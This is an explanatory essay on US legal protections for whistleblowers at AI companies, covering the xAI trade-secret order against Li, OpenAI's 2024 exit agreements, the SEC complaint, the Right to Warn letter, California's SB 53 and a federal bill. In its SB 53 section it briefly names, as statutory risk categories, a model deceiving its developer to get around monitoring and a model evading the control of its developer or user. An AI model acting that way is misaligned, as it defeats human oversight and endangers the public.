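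The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave Li three business days to hand over his phones, computers and online accounts for up to 14 days (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). He had to supply the passwords and help xAI reset any he claimed to have forgotten, although a California employer generally may not request passwords for personal accounts. He also had to list every place where he had stored xAI's confidential information. He could buy new devices and open new accounts, provided he moved nothing onto them from the old ones. The order banned him from deleting emails, messages or files in the meantime and required him to answer xAI's questions under oath.

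In many such cases, the court next appoints a neutral examiner, but Lin's order did not name one and left xAI to confirm that the confidential files were gone. In *Playboy Enterprises v. Welles* (1999), a federal court in San Diego appointed a computer specialist as an officer of the court to copy the defendant's hard drive. The specialist gave the copy to the defendant's lawyer, who picked out the relevant documents and withheld privileged ones (confidential exchanges with a lawyer), so Playboy never browsed the drive. This arrangement is slower and relies on the defendant's lawyer to search honestly, which a company may find hard to accept when it accuses the defendant of hiding evidence. But it is much safer for an employee whose phone holds messages to a regulator.

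Lin limited the search to devices and accounts that Li had created or used since he joined xAI. Its purpose was to find and remove the company's confidential information. If Li objected that material was privileged, he had to list it and produce the rest another way, for instance by having a third party copy his devices and redact the copies. He could also refuse specific demands by invoking the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, and both sides would then file arguments on whether he had to comply. The order contained no similar protection for messages to public authorities. Nothing suggests that Li was a whistleblower, but a judge who reused this order against a whistleblower would need to add that protection.

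### The new job

The harshest part of the order barred Li from having any role in generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) at OpenAI or any other competitor, or even discussing it with their staff, until xAI confirmed the deletion.

California normally refuses to keep people from new jobs in this way. Courts in some other states accept "inevitable disclosure", the theory that an employee in a similar new role will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that California rejects the theory because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into noncompetes. The DTSA also forbids orders that prevent someone from taking a job, but it allows conditions on the job if they rest on evidence of threatened misuse and not merely on what the person knows.

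Lin's ban seems to fit within that exception, since xAI had evidence of copied files and the ban was due to end once they were deleted. Li could also have worked for OpenAI on something else, but that was not much of a choice for a generative-AI researcher. xAI decided when to confirm the deletion, but the ban would expire on 7 October 2025 unless the judge or the parties extended it, which reduced the risk that the company would delay. Li was harmed before that date, because OpenAI withdrew his job offer after the order.

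xAI's early victory against Li weakened its separate suit against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, Beck Reed Riden points out, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used anything he took. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and dismissed it for good in June. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have revealed any. Bloomberg Government reported that she also did not consider asking new recruits about their past work to be encouraging theft. The dismissal does not settle the claims against Li himself, and no trial appears to have resolved them. The 2025 order was an emergency measure that did not finally decide whether he stole anything.

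Even a developer with a stronger case would struggle to prove that a rival had used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden contrasts AI models with the self-driving cars in *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), where an expert testified that a new rival could not have developed its driving abilities in ten weeks without stolen code. An outsider can rarely infer this about a frontier model, because every leading developer releases new capabilities quickly and these are hard to trace to particular files. Companies value clauses on returning files partly because it is much easier to prove that an engineer kept a file than that the file improved someone else's model.

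### The criminal cases

Developers have reason to fear theft. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the indictment, he copied information about Google's AI supercomputers into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, while secretly working for technology companies in China. When Google detected a later upload, he claimed he only wanted a record of his own work. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the hundreds of files he had taken earlier.

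Ding's false statement shows that a certificate does little to stop a determined thief. Google needed its logs, and the FBI needed a search warrant, to establish what he had taken. A warrant requires evidence and a judge's approval, and specifies what agents may look for.

In October 2026 the authorities arrested Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder. The accusation is unproven. If it is true, inspecting the engineer's accounts for copied files might have revealed nothing, because recording a conversation doesn't require downloading a document. A company could search offices for hidden devices or restrict who attends sensitive meetings without access to employees' private messages.

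These prosecutions support the case for secrecy about chips, code and unreleased research, and for quick access to a judge when files go missing, but not for a definition as broad as Google's. Prosecutors charged Ding over specific technical secrets, and he would have been just as guilty under a much narrower agreement.

### When a trade secret may go to an official or a lawyer

The DTSA also gives whistleblowers immunity, under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b). A person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court filings made under seal, which the public cannot read. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to a lawyer and use it in the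 case under similar restrictions.

Suppose an engineer finds that her company has lied to a government customer about a failed safety test. The immunity would protect her if she sent the test results in confidence to a federal investigator, even if they revealed a secret training method, but not if she gave them to a journalist. It also would not protect an engineer who thought a model was dangerous but did not suspect that anyone had broken a law. This may be the most serious limitation for AI workers, because a model can be dangerous without its developer breaking any law.

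The immunity is from trade-secret law, and the statute does not mention breach of contract, so a company might still sue over the NDA. In California, an obstacle to such a suit would be section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which forbids any rule that prevents employees from telling a government agency about what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Workers elsewhere may have to rely on other state laws or on a judge's refusal to enforce the contract. The immunity also does not excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence.

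A whistleblower may have to defend a lawsuit before benefiting from these protections. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken internal documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed whistleblower immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report wrongdoing. The judge's caution was reasonable because a thief could otherwise escape liability by giving a copy to a lawyer. But engineers who read about the case may decide that immunity doesn't protect them enough if they have to defend a lawsuit first.

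Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract that governs an employee's use of trade secrets or other confidential information, if it was signed or updated since the Act took effect in May 2016. They can instead refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. Under the Act, a company that omits the notice cannot recover attorney's fees from that employee, or the extra damages that courts can award for wilful and malicious theft, which can be up to twice the ordinary amount. The penalty is mild, because the company can still win ordinary damages and a court order.

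For this purpose, "employee" includes contractors and consultants. Anthropic's agreement for individual contractors has no express exception for whistleblowers. Unless the company gives the notice in a separate policy that the agreement refers to, it would lose those extra remedies against a contractor who took its trade secrets. The contractor would have the immunity either way, but might not know about it.

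## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the US securities regulator, 2024

Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreement on 17 May 2024, and within a week OpenAI had promised to drop the most disputed terms. Departing staff had been signing some version of the agreement since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Unlike the contracts in the Google and xAI lawsuits, it never came before a judge. In June 2024 whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that complaint has no known outcome.

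### What departing employees had to sign

Someone who resigned in early 2024 first received a notice letter in which OpenAI (2024) told them they had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep their vested units. These units, OpenAI's version of shares, gave the holder a claim on part of the company's future profits.

The second document was the release itself. In an ordinary general release, a departing employee gives up the right to sue over anything that happened during the job. OpenAI's release did this too, and the claims it covered included claims about whistleblowing. But it also contained promises that had nothing to do with lawsuits:

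- The employee would never make disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
- The employee would keep OpenAI's proprietary information secret unless the chief operating officer consented in writing. The definition included staffing, practices and "philosophies".
- The employee would not interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers or investors.
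- The employee would keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". They could tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and were liable if any of those people told someone else.

In return, the employee kept the units they had earned. An employee who broke the release could lose those units and owe OpenAI damages and legal fees. Most disputes would go to private arbitration, so other former employees might never have heard about it if one of them had won.

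The exit agreements made exceptions for former employees to give information to government agencies, obey court orders, talk about sexual harassment and use their rights under federal labour law. No exception covered warning the public about a dangerous model.

The letter allowed 60 days, but the release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven. Vox found that OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to consult a lawyer. The company told one employee who had asked for two more weeks that not signing could affect their equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, reports that the company did extend the deadline when people pressed it. He also spoke to a lawyer who writes employment agreements. The lawyer defended much of what OpenAI did but thought seven days was unacceptable. The release also waived age-discrimination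 claims, and federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider such a waiver.

### What refusing could cost

The rules for vesting and cancelling units appear in the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), one of the holding companies for OpenAI's equity. Under its standard schedule, a quarter of an employee's units vest after one year and the rest vest monthly over the next three.

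Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher named Dana receives 4,000 units worth $500 each and resigns after two and a half years. By then 2,500 units worth $1.25 million have vested, 1,000 from her first year and 1,500 from the next 18 months. The other 1,500 lapse whatever she does. If her salary is $300,000, the vested units are worth more than four years' pay.

| Dana's choice | OpenAI's response | Result for Dana |
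|---|---|---|
| Signs and stays silent | None | Keeps $1.25 million in units, which she can sell when OpenAI allows it |
| Signs, then criticises OpenAI | Proves a breach | Can lose the $1.25 million, and owes damages and legal fees |
| Refuses | Cancels the units | Loses the $1.25 million and must return any profits paid on the units since she left |
| Refuses | Bars her from selling | Keeps 2,500 units that she cannot turn into money |

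The last row reflects a real case. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. According to Vox, one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then warned him in new documents that he would not be eligible for future tender offers unless he signed. The equity documents gave the company complete discretion over who could take part, and Aestas members could not transfer their units privately without its consent.

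If Dana thinks there is a 20 percent chance that OpenAI will carry out either threat, refusing costs her $250,000 on average. Legal advice would cost much less. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed a few thousand dollars for an opinion on the contract. But Dana would have to find a lawyer within a week.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. He told a journalist that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", according to an article quoted in the forum thread *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. The New York Times later put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Because he never signed, he was free to reveal that the agreement existed.

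Mowshowitz believed that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. That seems to be wrong, since *Non-Disparagement Canaries* names other former employees who were not bound by the agreement, either because they had refused it or because OpenAI never offered it to them. Still, the secrecy clause had kept the terms from the public and from many of OpenAI's own staff.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after the first Vox report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. He said the provision should never have been in any document, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

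Four days later, Vox published documents that made these statements harder to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the holding company's papers, which contained the cancellation clause. Another clause let the company reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it fired. Kwon had signed a notice letter that plainly stated the threat to the units, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release.

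Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the clause. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare, and he could easily have missed a rule about cancelling equity among pages about tax and share transfers. That excuse is harder to make for Kwon, whose letter was short. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI was still using the terms on 29 April 2024, after it says it had noticed the problem.

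### How completely OpenAI released people

On 22 May 2024 OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. In a memo it then sent to former staff, OpenAI also promised not to cancel their vested units.

The wording of the emails varied. Some stated that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". OpenAI released one former employee, who had worked there in 2017, when staff had no equity, only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms (the latter restrict recruiting a company's staff or customers). The former employee wanted to announce the release, then realised that the secrecy clause might still forbid any mention of the old agreement. The human-resources department gave permission when asked.

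This makes it hard to count how many people OpenAI released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported a release. The post asked former staff who were free to criticise the company to say so, because each person who spoke would make the others' silence more informative. But Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox reports, replied that she was confident the retraction was wide. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed earlier had all told her they had been released. The only people she knew of who had signed after 2019 and not been released were those with mutual agreements, including Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get the email, but could get a release by asking. She was not surprised that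 most people had made no public statement. A former employee whom OpenAI had released suggested that most people don't want to be associated with a controversy, which seems more likely than a secret plan to release only a few.

Mowshowitz doubted that the memo bound OpenAI, since former employees had given nothing in return for it and the release required any amendment to be in writing and signed by both sides. His first objection is probably wrong under California law, which governed the release, because the state's Civil Code lets a party give up a right in writing without receiving anything for it. A statement that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement is weaker than such a waiver, because intentions can change, though a judge would probably be unsympathetic to a company that sent such a message and then sued.

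OpenAI's control over tender offers was a separate worry. The company told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell shares at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not address people who had refused to sign or had criticised the company. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI would treat current and former employees alike in future tender offers.

### Would the terms have stood up in court?

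In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum post, a lawyer argued that the agreement was completely unenforceable, with the caveats that the lawyer was not licensed in California and had seen only press reports. The documents that Vox published nevertheless support much of the reasoning.

Contract law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. An employer can often impose new terms on current staff because it offers continued employment in exchange. It can't offer that to someone who has already resigned. OpenAI asked departing employees for a new promise of lifelong silence in return for letting them keep units they had already earned.

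The lawyer also argued that the ban on criticism came as a surprise. A contract requires the parties to agree on the same thing, and the equity documents had told employees to expect only a general release. The Aestas agreement describes this as a release of claims about matters up to the date of departure. An employee who read that description carefully would have expected to give up lawsuits, but not to accept a ban on criticism.

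A commenter on *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* concluded from this wording that a departing employee could ignore OpenAI's document, have a lawyer write a plain release of claims, and deliver it within the 60 days. This would arguably satisfy the contract, and the employee would keep the units and the freedom to speak.

OpenAI would have had several replies. The lawyer cautioned that a contract can define "general release" more broadly than usual. The Aestas agreement doesn't seem to do so, but OpenAI's letter also relied on separate unit grant agreements that might. The lawyer also cautioned that courts rarely ask whether the two sides gave equal value, so even a small extra benefit, such as a promise by OpenAI not to criticise the employee, could make the employee's new promise binding. The release that Vox published contains no such promise from OpenAI, but the later papers linked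 signing to tender offers. Since OpenAI did not have to admit anyone to those sales, it could argue that access to them was the extra benefit.

Aestas was also a Delaware company, and Delaware courts give business partners wide freedom to agree to harsh terms. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the state's supreme court let a financial firm withhold payments from former partners who had joined competitors, because their partnership agreement allowed it. OpenAI could have cited the case to defend cancelling the units, although Cantor's partners had agreed to the specific condition in advance and OpenAI's staff apparently hadn't. Delivering a plain release was also risky in practice, because the company decided whether a release was proper, and an employee whose release it rejected might have had to sue to get the units back.

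Two employment laws could have partly helped former employees. Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code restricts exit agreements that stop people from disclosing conduct they reasonably believe to be unlawful. OpenAI's release had an exception for sexual harassment but no express one for other unlawful conduct. According to the forum thread, however, this law would not protect someone who criticised research that was reckless but legal. The thread also cites a 2023 decision in which the National Labor Relations Board objected to broad non-disparagement and secrecy terms in exit agreements. That decision rests on the same federal Act that came up in *Doe v. Google* and leaves the same gaps for supervisors and safety warnings.

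A former employee would probably have defeated the non-disparagement clause in California. Beth Barnes, head of research at the evaluator METR, signed the release when she left OpenAI and later wrote that, according to recent legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But winning might have removed only the non-disparagement clause, because the release provided that its other terms would survive. The earlier confidentiality agreement remained in force regardless.

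### Hilton's reading of the non-interference term

The non-interference term in OpenAI's release barred signers from interfering with the company's relationships with current and future staff, its founders, and the suppliers, investors and other companies it dealt with. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* interpreted this as forbidding any action that might damage OpenAI's finances. On that reading, a former employee could breach the term by helping to write a strict AI regulation.

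Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been subject to one of these agreements, thought this was much too broad. He argued that the term only stopped people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships, such as by using inside contacts to lure away a supplier.

The text mostly supports Hilton. It names particular relationships and does not mention the company's value. The next sentence of the release covers disparagement and would be almost unnecessary if "interfere" already covered every harmful statement. The word "investors" leaves some doubt, because a public warning could persuade an investor to withdraw. Courts often resolve such doubts against the company that wrote the contract, but under the terms of the release they were not to favour either side.

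*Non-Disparagement Canaries* was updated with Hilton's objection and an acknowledgment that he might be right. Few departing employees could have settled the question themselves in seven days, and someone with a million dollars at stake has good reason to assume the worse interpretation.

### Making earned pay depend on silence

Departing OpenAI employees had to promise not to criticise the company to keep their vested equity. Other companies often pay departing staff extra for such a promise, and those who refuse keep everything they have already earned. Vox compared cancelling vested equity to taking back salary after paying it, and a California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual".

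The lawyer who spoke to Mowshowitz saw it differently, arguing that people who accept equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause and that anyone who signs without legal advice is responsible for the result. OpenAI's researchers were well paid and had many other job offers. The equity documents had also warned them that they would have to sign something. A private company also has some legitimate interest in not enriching people who go on to attack it.

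These points would be stronger if OpenAI had shown recruits the full exit agreement before they accepted the job, when they could have asked for more salary or refused. Instead, employees saw the terms after they had done the work, and those with the most to lose were often those who had been there longest and knew the most. The agreement also restricts conscientious people the most, because they would keep a promise to stay quiet, while a cynical former employee might sign and speak anyway, assuming that OpenAI would never dare to sue.

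Barnes said she did not remember ever worrying about financial penalties and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought that if the clause affected her at all, it was because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements. In her experience, ordinary confidentiality clauses and the companies' informal power discouraged criticism more than the clause did. For example, a company could become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues.

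The secrecy clause seems to have had the least justification. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* listed former OpenAI staff who now worked in government AI institutes or at organisations that evaluate models. Hilton replied that most of these jobs did not involve criticising companies, and that such officials usually have other reasons to appear neutral. He is probably right about their daily work, but employers can manage a conflict of interest only if they know about it, and the release forbade officials to explain theirs. Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism raises some of the same concerns, though without OpenAI's threat to vested equity.

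### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". Hilton and Kokotajlo both signed it, while six others signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies to accept four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or retaliate against such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
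2. The company will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise these concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise these concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

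The first request would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreement without exposing any secrets. The fourth is much more contentious. An employee might decide that a process has "failed" merely because the board listened and disagreed, and then publish information that helps a competitor or a criminal. The signatories partly anticipated this by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

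They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Several companies later adopted whistleblowing policies, and California's SB 53 now protects some reports of danger. But in the summer of 2024, people who objected to OpenAI's contracts had to rely mainly on older laws. A rule about financial fraud was one of the most promising.

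### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC in June 2024. On 1 July their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to ask for an investigation. The Washington Post obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office and made it public in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, claimed that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from raising concerns with federal regulators.

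The letter made four allegations about OpenAI's agreements. Comparing the allegations with the exit release gives some idea of how strong they are, though the exhibits to the complaint may include other contracts.

| Allegation | Relevant term in the 2024 exit release |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC | The clause did not mention the SEC, but another clause let employees give information to any federal agency |
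| Employees needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities | The chief operating officer had to consent to any disclosure, though the same exception might override this |
| Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law | Permanent secrecy, with no specific exception for the SEC |
| Employees had to give up financial rewards meant for whistleblowers | A waiver of "any monetary or other recovery" in agency cases |

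The fourth allegation looks the strongest. Congress created whistleblower rewards in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and a whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. OpenAI could answer that the SEC pays these rewards from its own fund, so a waiver of money from OpenAI would not affect them. Only one of the two waivers in the release is limited to money from OpenAI, though, and most employees would not have noticed the difference.

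### Rule 21F-17 and earlier fines

The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which dates from 2011. The rule forbids any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". The SEC treats restrictive wording as an impediment in itself, so it does not have to show that a company sued anyone or that an employee stayed silent.

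| Company | Year | What its agreements required | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, an engineering contractor | 2015 | Witnesses in internal investigations needed the legal department's permission to discuss them | $130,000 |
| D. E. Shaw, an investment firm | 2023 | Staff could not disclose confidential information to outsiders, and had to declare on leaving that they had filed no complaints with government agencies in order to receive deferred pay | $10 million |
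| Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company | 2023 | Departing staff could report violations but had to give up any SEC reward | $225,000 |

KBR was the first company the SEC punished under the rule. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had used its confidentiality statement to stop someone from reporting, and KBR had written the statement before Dodd-Frank was passed. KBR agreed to correct the wording and contact people who had signed the statement. The whistleblowers' lawyers cited this case to argue that OpenAI's May 2024 reforms should not protect it from a penalty.

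Like OpenAI, D. E. Shaw made departing staff sign an agreement to receive money. The firm told employees in 2017 that they could talk to regulators, but left the restrictive wording in its contracts for years. The SEC is apparently less willing than the San Francisco judge in *Doe v. Google* to let a reassuring statement in one document make up for a restrictive one in another. OpenAI's position would be somewhat better, since the release itself contained the exception for agencies.

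Monolith's agreement resembles OpenAI's most closely. It also shows that a private company can break the rule, which applies to any "person". OpenAI was private too, but it sold equity to investors, so it could commit securities fraud.

A fine like Monolith's would hardly matter to OpenAI, which Vox said was then worth about $80 billion. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Because OpenAI had hundreds of former employees, those fines could add up to a much larger sum.

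### Why the rule does not cover safety as such

Rule 21F-17 protects reports about possible violations of securities law, because the SEC's job is to protect investors and markets. The agency has no general authority over dangerous products.

Suppose an engineer believes her company rushed the safety tests on a new model. If the company told investors it had completed those tests, she can report possible fraud, and her employer cannot legally use an NDA to stop her. If it told investors nothing about the tests, or admitted they were short, the same danger may involve no securities violation at all. The rule does not protect her if she takes the story to a newspaper or an independent AI researcher.

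The example is close to what some OpenAI staff described. In a letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a May 2024 launch date. Employees quoted in that report said OpenAI had "squeezed" the process. Whether this misled investors would depend on what OpenAI had promised them.

A company could therefore comply with the rule by adding a sentence that permits reports to the SEC and removing any waiver of whistleblower rewards, while leaving the rest of a ban on criticism in place. The SEC complaint was a good way to challenge badly drafted contracts, but even complete success would have met only a small part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted.

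### No public outcome

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told the Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August Grassley asked OpenAI to send him, by 15 August, its revised agreements, details of any requests from employees to disclose information to federal authorities, and the number, basis and outcome of any SEC investigations since 2023. Also on 1 August, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had already voided its non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

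As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine, settlement or decision to close the matter. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential and can end them without an announcement, so the lack of a record doesn't mean it rejected the complaint.

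## California's SB 53 and other laws on AI whistleblowing

Since January 2026 a California statute, SB 53, has protected some employees of AI companies who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Neither the SEC's Rule 21F-17 nor the federal trade-secret immunity protects reports of dangers that involve no lawbreaking. But SB 53 covers only a small group of employees and only very large-scale dangers. An older California law and the EU's rules cover some of the people it omits, as would a pending federal bill.

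### Who is protected, and for reporting what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include:

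- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to injury or property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A researcher who tests whether a model can help design a bioweapon clearly qualifies, but an engineer who makes training runs cheaper probably doesn't, even if she sees the same test results. The definition leaves open how much of a person's job must concern these risks, and whether someone still qualifies after leaving the company.

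A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

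This threshold excludes many harms. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm and contributes to 60 deaths in separate households over a year. An employee who warned about it would not be reporting a catastrophic risk, because no single incident killed more than 50 people. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which might rule out a complaint about a military use of the model.

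The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. But a company could dispute what counts as reasonable when nobody has seen the kind of catastrophe in question.

Employees may find it easier to use the other kind of protected report, which covers violations of SB 53's transparency rules. A large frontier developer, meaning one that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year together with its affiliates, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers also may not make materially misleading statements about these risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An employee who discovers that her company skipped a test promised in its framework can report the violation without having to estimate how many deaths could result.

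### Who may receive a report

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect disclosure to journalists, independent researchers or the public. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which is odd because companies must send their own incident reports there.

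A developer may not make, enforce or enter into any rule, policy or contract that prevents these reports. If a covered employee's contract had a confidentiality clause forbidding such a report to the Attorney General, the developer would break the law by entering into the contract, even if it never tried to enforce the clause.

The ban restricts non-disparagement clauses much less. A clause like the one in OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement would probably comply with SB 53, because a former employee barred from criticising the company in public could still write to an official. SB 53 also does not expressly prohibit inspecting an employee's devices, though a search meant to punish someone for a report could count as retaliation.

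Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending them one each year and having them acknowledge it. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomes this requirement and the protection for internal reports.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the person every month on its investigation, so it needs a way to reply to someone whose name it doesn't know. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director the report accuses. The section doesn't expressly forbid managers from trying to work out who wrote a report,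 and in a team of six the details alone might be enough to identify the person.

### What happens after retaliation

Suppose a covered employee reports a danger in March and the company dismisses her in May, citing a reorganisation. In court she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report.

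An employee who sues can also ask for a temporary order, such as one giving her job back while the case continues. The judge must consider whether her treatment would deter other covered employees from speaking, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

These rules help plaintiffs but do little to punish the company. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53's transparency rules, but the law sets no such penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower. It also gives whistleblowers no share of a fine, unlike the SEC's reward programme.

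Protection also depends on the kind of danger an employee reports. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Child-safety concerns about a product would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so to be protected she would need to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

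### The older rule for every employee

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry. An employer may not stop them from reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, or retaliate if they do. They may report to any government or law-enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation. They may also testify to a public body conducting an inquiry.

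Section 1102.5 covers many more people and subjects than SB 53, from unpaid wages to fraud, but it does not cover dangers that break no law. SB 53 makes that limit less serious for AI workers, because failing to follow a published safety framework now violates state law. The California Legislature expressly preserved the right of employees outside SB 53's covered group to report violations under section 1102.5.

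Section 1102.5 also covers reports of violations that the recipient already knows about. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a bar worker complained to the owner about unpaid wages that he presumably knew were owed. The California Supreme Court held that the section protected her. An AI company could not defeat a claim under the section merely by showing that managers had already read the alarming test results.

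### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill, would protect workers outside California. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a version in the House. In his office's press release *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley argued that companies' alleged use of restrictive NDAs and severance terms discourages people from talking to the government, including Congress.

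The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so the chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides might well count as such a danger. It would cover reports to recipients including regulators, law-enforcement agencies, members of Congress and supervisors, but again not reports to the press.

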